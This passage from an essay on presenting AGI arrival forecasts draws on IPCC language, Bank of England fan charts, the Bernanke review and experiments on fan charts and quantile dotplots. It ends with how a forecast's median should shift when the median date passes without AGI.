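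He adds that the same words would sum up his own distribution, and they don't fit it well. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so next year is too early for its start and six presidential terms fall far short of its end. He also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, while Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI over roughly the same period at about one in two. The two milestones differ, but a summary that seems to suit both forecasts has lost something that a government would want to know. Adding the median would fix most of this:

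> There are even odds of AGI by the end of 2030. It could come next year or take 24 years, and there is a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range.

### What AGI forecasters can't borrow from the IPCC

An IPCC "likely" comes out of a process that can take three to four years. As the IPCC workshop's organisers describe it, authors assess the published research and send drafts to outside experts and governments. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and the answers. Delegates from its 195 member governments then go through the summary line by line and almost always reach a consensus.

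AGI forecasters have nothing like this. They don't agree on what they are forecasting, which evidence counts, or how to turn it into a date. An intergovernmental panel might help, but it would have to work faster than the IPCC. The AI Futures Project moved its medians by more than a year between January and April 2026, so a report that took three years to approve could be badly out of date by the time it appeared.

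A panel that followed the 2010 guidance might not be able to use likelihood words for AGI. It would probably have to describe the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, and in that case Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give only that description. They allow distributions from formal expert surveys, but only with high or very high confidence, which nobody could honestly claim for a survey about AGI.

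Some IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues complained that the panel's scales suit physics better than social science. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" AGI timelines also depend on human decisions, such as how much companies invest and whether governments intervene.

Forecasters should still publish their probabilities. Governments have to plan for AGI whether or not the experts agree, and one person's 50% is more useful to them than a note that agreement is low. But the forecaster should make clear whose probability it is. "Kokotajlo gives even odds by 2030" is accurate, but "AGI is about as likely as not by 2030" makes one person's estimate sound like the finding of an expert panel, and no such panel exists.

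In the IPCC's advice, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion, which a forecasting group can do in an afternoon without convening a panel.

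## How central bank fan charts work and why the Bank of England dropped them

Central banks have often shown uncertainty in charts, whereas the IPCC mostly describes it in words. The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation near a target, which is now 2%. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so the Bank has to forecast inflation two or three years ahead. In February 1996 it began publishing that forecast as a fan chart. A line shows past inflation, and shaded bands that widen further into the future show the forecast.

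From 1993, before it adopted the fan chart, the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a central line through a blue area, whose edges were one average forecast error above and below the line. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 guide to the fan chart by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains that the Bank gave up the earlier chart because readers paid too much attention to small changes in the line and often mistook the edges of the blue area for limits. The Bank expected inflation to end up outside those edges almost half of the time.

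### How the committee built the fan

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee has set interest rates and been responsible for the forecast since 1997. For each fan chart, it chose the most likely path for inflation, the width of the fan, and the skew, which is how much more risk there was on one side of the path than on the other.

The Bank first set the fan's width using its forecast errors over the previous ten years. The committee then widened or narrowed the fan if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.

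To set the skew, the committee considered specific ways the central path might be wrong. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks, which gave many of their customers a windfall. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but that if this was wrong, they would probably spend more. To allow for such a risk, staff reran the forecast with a different assumption, and the committee decided how probable that assumption was. Staff then multiplied each risk's effect on inflation by its probability and added up the results to get the gap between the mean forecast and the most likely one.

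These choices determine a curve called the two-piece normal, which joins halves of two different bell curves at the mode. If *m* is the mode, *s*₁ the standard deviation of the lower half and *s*₂ that of the upper half, the density at an inflation rate *x* is:

- below the mode: *A* × e^(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*₁²)
- above the mode: *A* × e^(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*₂²)

Here *A* = √(2/π) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂), which makes the total probability 1. Britton and colleagues write the same curve with one number for width and one for skew. Two useful results follow:

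- chance of falling below the mode = *s*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂)
- mean − mode = √(2/π) × (*s*₂ − *s*₁), or about 0.8 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

If the mode is 2%, exactly on target, with *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 2 percentage points, only one third of the probability lies below the central line. The median is about 2.6% and the mean is 2.8%. A committee that published this chart would be showing a central line that hits the target while believing that inflation had a two-thirds chance of overshooting it.

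To draw the darkest band, staff started at the mode and moved outwards in both directions, adding the most likely remaining values until the band covered 10% of the probability. They then added paler bands in pairs, each pair covering another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. The remaining 10% was the white space outside the fan. In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.9% to 2.3% and the whole fan from 0.4% to 5.3%. The median and the mean both fall outside the darkest band, so a reader who looked in that band for the average outcome would get it wrong.

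The Bank's central line was therefore a mode, like the year in AI 2027, and it drew similar criticism. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, pointed out that a mode understates average inflation when most of the risk is on the upside, and that the definition of monetary stability referred to average inflation. Publishing the mode makes sense if small misses are as bad as large ones, which Wallis thought unrealistic. This is also unrealistic for AGI, because a government that has prepared for 2028 loses much less if AGI comes in 2029 than if it comes in 2045.

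Wallis proposed an alternative fan chart that leaves equal probability above and below each band. AGI forecasters' 80% intervals do the same, with a 10% chance above the interval and 10% below.

The fan charts did reasonably well as forecasts. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) found that inflation and growth outcomes were distributed broadly as the bands implied, though six years of results were too few for strong conclusions. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so.

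### Bernanke's objections

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), this was more than eight percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts, and rises in energy prices after those forecasts were made accounted for about half of the error. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

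Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, concluded that the accuracy of the Bank's forecasts had worsened about as much as that of other central banks' forecasts. He still wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts. He agreed that their width dramatically illustrated how uncertain economic forecasts are, but he thought the charts had weak foundations and that few people looked at them.

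He thought past forecast errors were a defensible starting point, but he objected to the committee's subsequent changes to the width and skew, which appeared to have little or no explicit basis in data and so conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically working out how a change in one should affect the others. Doing that properly would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

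Forecasts of several AGI milestones have the same problem. If a group publishes separate curves for the Automated Coder and TED-AI, readers can't tell from them how much a delay in the first milestone would delay the second.

Bernanke's evidence that few people looked at the charts came from interviews. Most of the journalists and people in financial markets he spoke to thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and he noted that news reports rarely showed them. He didn't test whether readers who saw a fan chart understood it. But the finding should worry anyone who hopes a good chart will replace the single year in headlines about AGI. The Bank published fan charts every quarter for almost three decades, and the journalists who covered every forecast still paid most attention to the central line.

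He also objected to how the Bank produced the central line. The Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would do what it had announced, whether or not the committee believed either. In February 2021 it forecast high unemployment because the government's furlough scheme, which paid workers during the pandemic, was officially due to end, although most people expected ministers to extend it.

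A fan around a line like that isn't centred on what the committee expects. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, and many readers will similarly mistake them for the dates the forecasters expect.

Bernanke recommended replacing the fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty. It could include the Bank's record of forecast errors, an analysis of recent errors and a discussion of the main risks, illustrated with scenarios.

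AGI forecasters can borrow the scenarios, but they can't base the width of a distribution on past errors. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can measure how far off earlier forecasts of its date were. The width has to come mostly from judgement, which Bernanke would presumably find uncomfortable. But a single date would also be a judgement, and it would hide how unsure the forecaster is.

### From fans to scenarios

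The Bank said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, but it gave up its fan charts gradually. In October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep the charts "for now" and base them on past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of skewing the charts. This ended the 1996 design, since the new charts showed the usual size of the Bank's errors but no longer showed which way the committee thought its current forecast might be wrong.

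The Bank of England went further in April 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that month contained three scenarios and no central forecast, so there was nothing to draw a fan around.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
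| A | Follow the path implied by futures markets | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Peak at a similar level but stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

Two months later Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended the central forecast and the fan chart in a speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He said the Bank had left out its central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published an "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. But that single scenario represented the committee's best guess, while none of the three scenarios in April 2026 did.

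Taylor argued that the Bank would be just as uncertain without fan charts: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He praised the charts for showing uncertainty and when the risks were lopsided, and as a reminder that single-number forecasts are fragile, a point on which he cited an experiment by McMahon and colleagues. He conceded part of Bernanke's case, since he thought the Bank had muddled statistics with ad hoc judgements and had sometimes got the central forecast or the skew wrong, but he saw these as reasons to make better fan charts.

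Taylor also argued that scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution. Without one, readers will make their own assumptions. He passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that when the number of scenarios is odd, people tend to assume the middle one is the central forecast. In April the middle scenario was B, but when Taylor plotted the forecast that the Bank's usual method would have produced, it fell between A and B.

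Bank staff have since tried to estimate the scenarios' probabilities. In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the mixture of A, B and C that best matched the range of inflation rates British firms expected. The best mixture gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to B, one third to C and almost none to A. When they compared the scenarios' projected interest rates with what financial markets expected, C's weight rose to two-fifths.

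Taylor placed C at roughly the 95th percentile of the energy prices implied by options markets, which makes it sound much less likely. The three figures measure different things, and none is the committee's own probability for C. Readers could reasonably have reached very different conclusions about how seriously to take an inflation rate above 6%.

By November 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection, along with two scenarios.

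Bernanke and Taylor both wanted the Bank to keep a central forecast, add scenarios and explain the risks, and disagreed mainly about whether the fan chart was worth repairing. Taylor's point about baselines seems more important for AGI than for inflation. People who read three inflation scenarios without probabilities know what inflation has been like for most of their lives. They have no such experience of AGI, and a group that gave them only scenarios like AI 2027 and AI 2040 would not tell them how likely either was.

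### Turning a fan into arrival dates

AGI forecasters can't simply copy the Bank's chart, because the Bank forecasts how high inflation will be at a given date, such as autumn 2028, while they forecast when an event they have already defined will happen.

A fan chart can still help if some measure of AI capability rises over time and a certain level of it counts as AGI. The forecaster draws a fan for the measure and a horizontal line at that level. At each date, the share of the fan's probability above the line is the chance that AI has already reached that level. Plotting that share for every date gives a cumulative curve like those in the first section.

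In practice the forecaster would count the paths in a Monte Carlo simulation. The measure should track the best AI so far, so that no path can cross the line and then fall back below it.

The top edge of an 80% fan crosses the threshold first, at the date with 10% cumulative probability, and the bottom edge crosses last, at the 90% date. The median line crosses at the median date. If the central line showed the mode, as the Bank's did, its crossing date would be hard to interpret, because the most likely path for capability won't generally cross the threshold in the most likely year.

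METR's measurements of AI are suitable for an example. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Take 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, as the threshold:

- doublings needed = log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2
- doubling every 3.6 months: 6.2 × 3.6 = 22 months, or autumn 2028
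- doubling every 2.5 months: 16 months, or March 2028
- doubling every 6 months: 37 months, or the end of 2029

The 2,000 hours are an illustration, not a definition of AGI. An AI at that level would still fail at half of its year-long software projects, and it might be poor at other kinds of work. The threshold is closer to the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo estimated in April would require a task length of about a year.

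AI reaches the threshold about 7 months earlier than in the middle case under the fastest doubling and about 15 months later under the slowest, so the dates have the same long right tail as the forecasts in the first section.

To turn these cases into a fan, suppose the forecaster's median doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 10% chance that it is shorter than 2.5 months and a 10% chance that it is longer than 6 months. The table gives the fan's edges in hours. The last column assumes that the doubling time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, stretched on the slow side to fit all three figures.

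| Date | Top edge of 80% fan | Median | Bottom edge of 80% fan | Share of paths above 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 750 | 270 | 110 | 1% |
| November 2028 | 21,000 | 2,700 | 430 | 57% |
| November 2029 | 580,000 | 28,000 | 1,700 | 88% |

The last column is the forecast of when AI reaches the threshold. The forecaster could publish it as "even odds by autumn 2028 (80% chance: March 2028 to the end of 2029)". Some of the other numbers are absurd if taken literally. For example, 580,000 hours is about 290 years of one person's work. This doesn't affect the conversion, which depends only on whether a path is above or below the line.

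This distribution is still too narrow, because it treats the threshold as known. Raising or lowering the threshold tenfold would add or remove 3.3 doublings, moving the median a year later or earlier. Forecasters can easily disagree by that much about how long a task AI must handle before it can run a research project or replace a team of engineers. Those who are unsure should draw a separate threshold for each simulated path, at random, from the values they consider plausible.

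Every path in the example also reaches 2,000 hours eventually, because the doubling never stops. A forecaster who thinks progress could stall needs to include some paths that level off below 2,000 hours. The share of paths that do so is the probability of never reaching that level. The Bank did not have this problem, because every quarter has an inflation rate.

One clear advantage of a capability fan over a distribution of AGI dates is that people can start checking it within months. On the assumptions above, there is an 80% chance that METR's figure for November 2027 will be between 110 and 750 hours. If it turned out to be 1,500 hours, the forecaster would have good reason to revise the doubling times long before anyone knew when AGI would arrive. This check depends on METR still being able to produce a figure, and METR warned in the same November report that the relevant abilities are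 getting harder to measure.

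## Which charts people read correctly

Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to drop its fan charts, but he didn't test whether people could read them. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a working paper the Bank published in July 2026, tested this by comparing fan charts with five other formats. It also reports a second experiment on how people's beliefs change when a forecast turns out to be wrong. All of the forecasts were of inflation, so the results apply most directly to fan charts of AI capability, like the one built from METR's figures. For charts of AGI arrival dates, the closest evidence comes from experiments with predictions of bus arrival times.

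### Six ways to draw one forecast

McMahon and colleagues recruited 300 people who were representative of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists, central bank staff and economics PhD students. Each person saw several charts of invented inflation figures with a forecast for the next three periods. Roughly 150 members of the public saw each format:

- **Point forecast:** a single line.
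- **Fan chart:** a line with shaded bands covering 70% and 90% of the probability.
- **Range:** a line between two dotted lines that enclose 99%.
- **Box and whisker:** a box covering 50%, with whiskers reaching to 99%.
- **Dot plot:** nine dots per period, each showing one forecaster's most likely value. The US Federal Reserve publishes a chart like this.
- **Speedometer:** a dial pointing to the most likely value, with coloured zones labelled with their probabilities.

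People received a £3 fee, plus up to £2.10 for correct answers. The last two columns of the table show how many correctly identified the probability that inflation would be between two stated values, choosing from options such as "50–74%".

| Format | Ease of reading out of 7 (public) | Found the most likely value (public) | Worked out a probability (public) | Worked out a probability (experts) |
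|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 65% |

The extra lines and shading didn't hide the central forecast. About 80% of the public found the most likely value in every format, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant. Adding a band to a forecast therefore probably won't distract readers from its main date.

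Half of the public could work out a probability from the fan chart. That is 50 percentage points more than with the point forecast, but the gap is less impressive than it sounds because a point forecast contains no probabilities to read. Nearly all the experts recognised this and answered that they couldn't tell, yet their score in the table is still zero. The range's low score may also be a little unfair, since the researchers classed one of the wrong answers as understandable.

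Some people also apparently treated the forecast as certain, and the bands did not correct this. When the researchers asked where inflation was heading, people could answer that it would "definitely" or "most likely" rise, fall or stay the same. About 70% of the public correctly chose "most likely" with the point forecast, and 68% did with the fan chart.

People read the speedometer about as accurately as the fan chart, and the public did slightly better with it on the researchers' combined accuracy score. But people found it the hardest format to read. Experts rated it 3.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.8 for the fan chart.

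When asked how much uncertainty a point forecast of inflation showed, half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell, and the other half thought there was little. This seems to conflict with the weather experiments described earlier, in which people who saw a single temperature imagined a wider spread than people who saw a range. Perhaps most people know from experience how wrong weather forecasts can be, but not how wrong inflation forecasts can be. They have even less experience of AGI forecasts, so a single date such as "2030" may well sound more certain to them than a single temperature such as "18°C".

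The dot plot misled people in much the same way. It shows how much forecasters disagree, which can be much less than each forecaster's own uncertainty. But many people, including some experts, took closely spaced dots as a sign of low uncertainty. More than three-quarters of the public also inferred specific probabilities from point forecasts and dot plots, although neither format showed any.

AGI forecasts often appear as a row of different people's medians. On such a chart, the AI Futures Project's three August 2026 medians for the Automated Coder would make the date seem known to within a year or so, even though Lifland's 90% date was 2070.

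### What a fan chart does after a miss

The second experiment involved about 800 people, also representative of the British public, who each went through it twice. The paper's abstract counts the resulting 1,600 sets of answers as participants. Each run had four stages:

1. People saw 12 years of invented inflation figures and the central bank's past forecasts. They then gave their own forecasts, with ranges, for the current year and the next two.
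2. They saw the bank's new forecast, either as a point forecast or with a fan covering 70% or 90% of the probability, and could revise their answers.
3. They learned what inflation had been in the current year. It missed the bank's forecast by a large or small amount, in a direction chosen at random. They could revise again.
4. They saw an updated forecast from the bank, in the same format as before, and revised for the last time.

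The researchers then measured how far each person's forecast for the final year was from the bank's. At the start, 65% of people were within half a percentage point of it. Seeing the bank's forecast raised that share to 90%, a single miss brought it back down to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it to 84%.

The format affected how far a miss moved people's expectations from the bank's forecast. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it took inflation further from where the bank expected it to end up. The table shows how many percentage points further from the bank's forecast people's expectations were if they had seen a fan chart rather than a point forecast. Negative numbers mean they were closer.

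| When | Comparing each person's two runs | Comparing different people, first run only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After a miss of any kind | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| After the updated forecast | +0.01 | +0.04 |

In the last column, only +0.05 and −0.15 are statistically significant. In the middle column, all values are significant except −0.01 and +0.01.

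McMahon and colleagues describe the fan chart as an insurance policy, with a benefit about five times its downside. That ratio compares the largest benefit in the middle column with a downside of about 0.05. If the first-run figures are used for both, the benefit is only three times the downside. Fan charts made no clear difference when averaged over all kinds of miss. They still seem worth having because the downside is tiny and the protection comes after the worst misses, but the evidence doesn't show that they help after ordinary ones.

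The protection also disappeared once people saw the updated forecast. The researchers point out that they paid people to stay attentive. Outside an experiment, someone who feels let down by a forecaster may never look at the next forecast, and the damage from the miss would then last longer.

People in the same experiment also judged uncertainty badly. At each stage they gave a range meant to "almost certainly" include the true inflation rate. Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range less than 1.25 percentage points wide, which was the width of the range containing just the middle half of past inflation rates. If inflation followed a bell curve, a 95% range would be nearly three times that wide. Some people may have been gambling, since narrower ranges earned more money if they were right.

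The 90% fan helped slightly, widening people's ranges by about 0.12 points, while the 70% fan made no clear difference at that stage. Both gave similar protection after a miss, so the wider fan was the better choice overall. An AGI forecaster who can show only one band should therefore use an 80% or 90% band rather than a 50% one, though even a wide band will probably leave many readers too confident.

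### Whether a band weakens the forecast

Central bankers have worried that people will take a forecast less seriously if it comes with an uncertainty band. Rholes and Petersen tested this in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (2020), using small artificial economies in a laboratory. Groups of seven people forecast inflation over 60 periods, and their forecasts partly determined the inflation that followed. Some groups saw a central bank's projection as a single path, some saw the path with a band of one standard deviation on either side, and some saw no projection.

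When people saw only the path, 41% of their forecasts for the next period matched the bank's almost exactly. Adding the band reduced this to 34%. In other sessions, where each person had an economy to themselves, it reduced the share from 38% to 25%. People who saw the band were also less sure of their own forecasts.

A central bank has good reason to want people to adopt its central forecast. If they expect 2% inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps to bring it about. An AGI forecaster has much less reason to want everyone to adopt the median. If the median is 2030, readers who see how wide the distribution is and become less sure of that date have understood the forecast better.

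Kostyshyna and Petersen (2023), in *Communicating Inflation Uncertainty and Household Expectations*, surveyed 5,000 Canadian households in spring 2020. On average, respondents expected inflation of 7–8% when it was actually about 1.9%. The researchers gave some of them the Bank of Canada's forecast of 2%, and others the same forecast with a 95% confidence interval. The forecast with the interval brought expectations closer to 2% than the single number did, which the researchers had not expected. McMahon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that single numbers work better at first, but the study found the reverse for the Bank's own forecast.

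Adding a range didn't always help. When the figure came from professional forecasters, people who also saw the range were six percentage points less likely to settle on the central number.

The Bank's forecast also had a longer-lasting effect on people who had seen it without an interval, and some of that effect remained in a follow-up survey six months later. By then, the effect of ranges also depended on education. Compared with precise figures, ranges raised inflation expectations by about a point among the least educated and lowered them by about 1.2 points among the more educated. Nearly everyone's expectations had started far too high, so ranges made the more educated more accurate and the least educated less accurate.

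AGI forecasters usually want people to remember a forecast for more than six months, which is another reason to put one simple statement first and the range after it.

### When will the bus come?

Like an AGI forecast, and unlike an inflation forecast, a bus forecast predicts when an event will happen, and its distribution also skews right. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot to show that distribution on a phone. The plot turns a probability curve into a small number of dots that people can count.

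To make one with 20 dots:

1. Divide the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability, so that each slice holds 5%.
2. Find the date in the middle of each slice. These are the dates with cumulative probabilities of 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%.
3. Place a dot above each date, stacking dots that fall close together.

In a quantile dotplot of bus arrival times, each dot represents a 5% chance. The dots form taller stacks around the more likely times, so the shape of the distribution is still visible. To find the chance that the bus comes within ten minutes, a rider counts the dots up to the ten-minute mark and multiplies by 5%. Kay and colleagues spaced the dots evenly by probability because randomly drawn dots would give a slightly different picture every time.

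One study compared dot plots with a density curve on 541 people, most of whom already used a bus app. With 20 dots, people's estimates of a probability typically varied by about 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for the density curve. A plot with 100 dots did no better than the curve, probably because people don't want to count that many. People can recognise a group of up to about five objects without counting, and the stacks in the 20-dot plot were rarely taller than that. However, people found the density curve more attractive, rating it 66 out of 100, compared with 43 for the 20-dot plot.

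Later work has mostly supported quantile dotplots. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which people drew better conclusions from them than from intervals. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used the same design of 20 dots, each representing a 5% probability.

Reading a probability correctly is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people decide 40 times when to leave for a bus, with real money at stake. They could waste time by leaving too early, or miss the bus and have to wait for the next one. In one version, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop.

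People who saw a 50-dot plot made decisions worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw a 20-dot plot did almost as well.

A cumulative curve did too, although earlier research had found such curves hard for the public to read. Fernandes and colleagues drew it to show the chance that the bus had *not* yet come, because riders want to know whether they can still catch it. A government could use an AGI forecast in the same way to see how likely a law is to take effect before AGI arrives. For a law that takes effect in January 2029, that chance is about 70% in the lognormal example from the first section.

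Density curves and interval plots led to worse decisions than the dots or the cumulative curve. This is awkward for AGI forecasters because the density curve is one of their two usual charts. Its peak also draws attention to the mode.

Sentences that gave a single probability had mixed results. Some people read that the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving at a stated time or later. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but the 85% version was hardly better than no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that a single probability suits some decisions and not others. "Even odds by the end of 2030" has the same limitation. It helps someone deciding whether to bet on AGI by then, but a regulator who can accept only a 10% risk of being late needs the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving.

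The advantage over a single number might be larger for AGI forecasts than it was in this experiment. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every distribution in the experiment had a different average, so a perfect reasoner who knew the full set could have identified the distribution from its average alone. Readers of AGI forecasts can't do that, because two forecasts with the same median may have very different spreads.

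### An AGI forecast in 20 dots

A quantile dotplot of the lognormal example has the years along the bottom. It has one dot above 2026, three above 2027, two each above 2028, 2029 and 2030, one above 2031, two above 2032 and one above 2033. The other six dots are above 2035, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2047 and 2061, one for each year.

The result looks like a low hill on the left with a trail of single dots leading away to the right. A reader can answer several questions by counting:

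| Question | Dots | Answer from the dots | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of AGI by the end of 2027? | 4 | 20% | 18% |
| By the end of 2028? | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| By the end of 2030? | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| After 2040? | 3 | 15% | 14% |

The tallest stack of dots is in 2027, the most likely year, but readers can also see that 16 of the 20 dots come later, which a headline giving only that year would leave out.

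The plot can also include the chance that AGI never arrives. A forecaster who puts that at 10% would spread 18 dots over the dates and place the other two in a box on the right marked "never". The box could also hold very late dates to save space. In this example, the 2061 dot makes the chart about twice as wide as one ending in the mid-2040s and squeezes the years most readers care about into one side.

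Some readers of hurricane maps mistake the edge of the shaded cone for a boundary. A dotplot has no shaded edge, but some readers may still take the last dot as the latest possible date, so the caption should state that AGI could arrive later.

A bigger danger is that readers will think the 20 dots are 20 experts. The Federal Reserve's chart uses dots in exactly that way, and some people in the rain study made the same mistake with a percentage. A caption could prevent this:

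> This chart shows one forecaster's view. Each of the 20 dots is a 5% chance, and ten fall before 2031, so the forecaster gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2030. AGI could also arrive later than the last dot.

The median belongs on the chart itself. Kay and colleagues rejected a design that put the predicted time at the edge of the screen, because people could read it there and ignore the uncertainty. In trial runs by Fernandes and colleagues, people did about equally well whether or not the charts showed the most likely time, so adding it probably does little harm.

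### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested forecasts that extend nearly as far ahead as AGI forecasts. The inflation charts covered only a few periods ahead, and the buses came within half an hour. Someone who can weigh a 10% chance of a bus being 15 minutes late may not think sensibly about a 10% chance that AGI is 18 years away.

The evidence on skewed distributions also comes only from bus arrival times. Rholes and Petersen used symmetric bands and left skewed ones for later research. Kay and colleagues' arrival times were all skewed to the right. People slightly overestimated probabilities with every chart, and the researchers thought the skew might be the reason. The same tendency could make people overestimate how likely AGI is to arrive early, but nobody has checked.

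Nobody has tested capability fans either. The METR example would need a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value, and readers would have to find the dates at which the fan's edges cross the threshold. McMahon and colleagues asked only about inflation at a given date, which requires reading straight up from the date axis, and half of the members of the public they asked still got the probability wrong. A capability fan is probably best for specialists, with a dotplot or cumulative curve of the dates beside it for everyone else.

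The participants also had more information than readers of an AGI forecast do. McMahon and colleagues showed them 12 years of past inflation, and Fernandes and colleagues told them the result of each of their 40 decisions. Decisions made with the best bus charts improved by about five percentage points over the experiment. Readers of an AGI forecast can't practise in this way, because AGI will arrive at most once.

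Researchers could run a first test by showing people the lognormal example as a single year, a range, a density curve, a cumulative curve and 20 dots, then asking each person for the chance of AGI by 2028 and after 2040. At the rates McMahon and colleagues paid, paying 300 participants would cost at most £1,530.

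## What it means when the median date passes without AGI

A flat prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030 is wrong if 2030 ends without it. A distribution is harder to prove wrong because it gives some probability to almost every outcome. A single outcome refutes it only if the forecaster gave that outcome no chance, and is strong evidence against it only if the forecaster thought that outcome very unlikely. Otherwise, identifying a bad forecaster requires collecting many forecasts and checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

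A forecast hasn't failed just because its median date has passed without AGI. A calibrated forecaster expects that to happen half the time. At the start of 2026, the forecaster in the lognormal example had a median wait of five years, which means they gave a 50% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by January 2031. If it doesn't, people should still trust the forecast a little less, and it's possible to calculate how much.

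### How much a missed median counts

Suppose a rival forecaster has a distribution with the same spread (*σ* = 1) but a median wait of 20 years. In January 2031 there is still no AGI, and an onlooker compares the chances that the two had given to this:

- first forecaster: 50%, by the definition of a median
- rival: ln(5 ÷ 20) = −1.39, so 91.7% of the rival's distribution lies beyond year 5
- ratio: 91.7 ÷ 50 = 1.8

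Under Bayes' rule, an onlooker multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. If they had thought the two equally likely to be right, they should now favour the rival by 1.8 to 1, or about 65:35.

No rival can gain more than 2 to 1 from a missed median. Even someone who was certain that AGI is impossible gave its absence a 100% chance, which is only twice the first forecaster's 50%. Later dates count for more:

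| Date that passes without AGI | Chance the forecaster gave to this | Chance the rival gave to this | Odds in the rival's favour | 50:50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 (mode) | 84% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 | 54:46 |
| January 2031 (median) | 50% | 92% | 1.8 to 1 | 65:35 |
| January 2036 | 24% | 76% | 3.1 to 1 | 76:24 |
| January 2044 (end of 80% interval) | 10% | 54% | 5.4 to 1 | 84:16 |

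Each row includes the evidence from the rows above it. The first row matters most for scenarios named after a modal year, because the passing of that year provides almost no evidence.

Evidence against early forecasts builds up slowly as years pass without AGI. An early arrival would shift the odds at once, and by much more than a year of waiting does. If AGI came at the end of 2028, the onlooker should favour the first forecaster by 5.3 to 1.

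### Why the median moves later when nothing happens

When January 2031 passes without AGI, the forecaster has to discard the half of the distribution that lies in the past. The new median splits the remaining half in two, so it falls on the date by which the forecaster originally gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving. That date is 5 × e^0.674, or 9.8, years from the start of the forecast, in October 2035. The median has moved almost five years later, even though the forecaster has not changed any of the assumptions behind the original distribution.

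The drift begins well before the median passes. The table shows the example forecaster's median at the start of various years, if AGI has not arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else:

| Start of | Median | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | January 2031 | 5.0 |
| 2027 | May 2031 | 4.3 |
| 2028 | April 2032 | 4.3 |
| 2029 | May 2033 | 4.4 |
| 2031 | October 2035 | 4.8 |
| 2036 | January 2042 | 6.0 |

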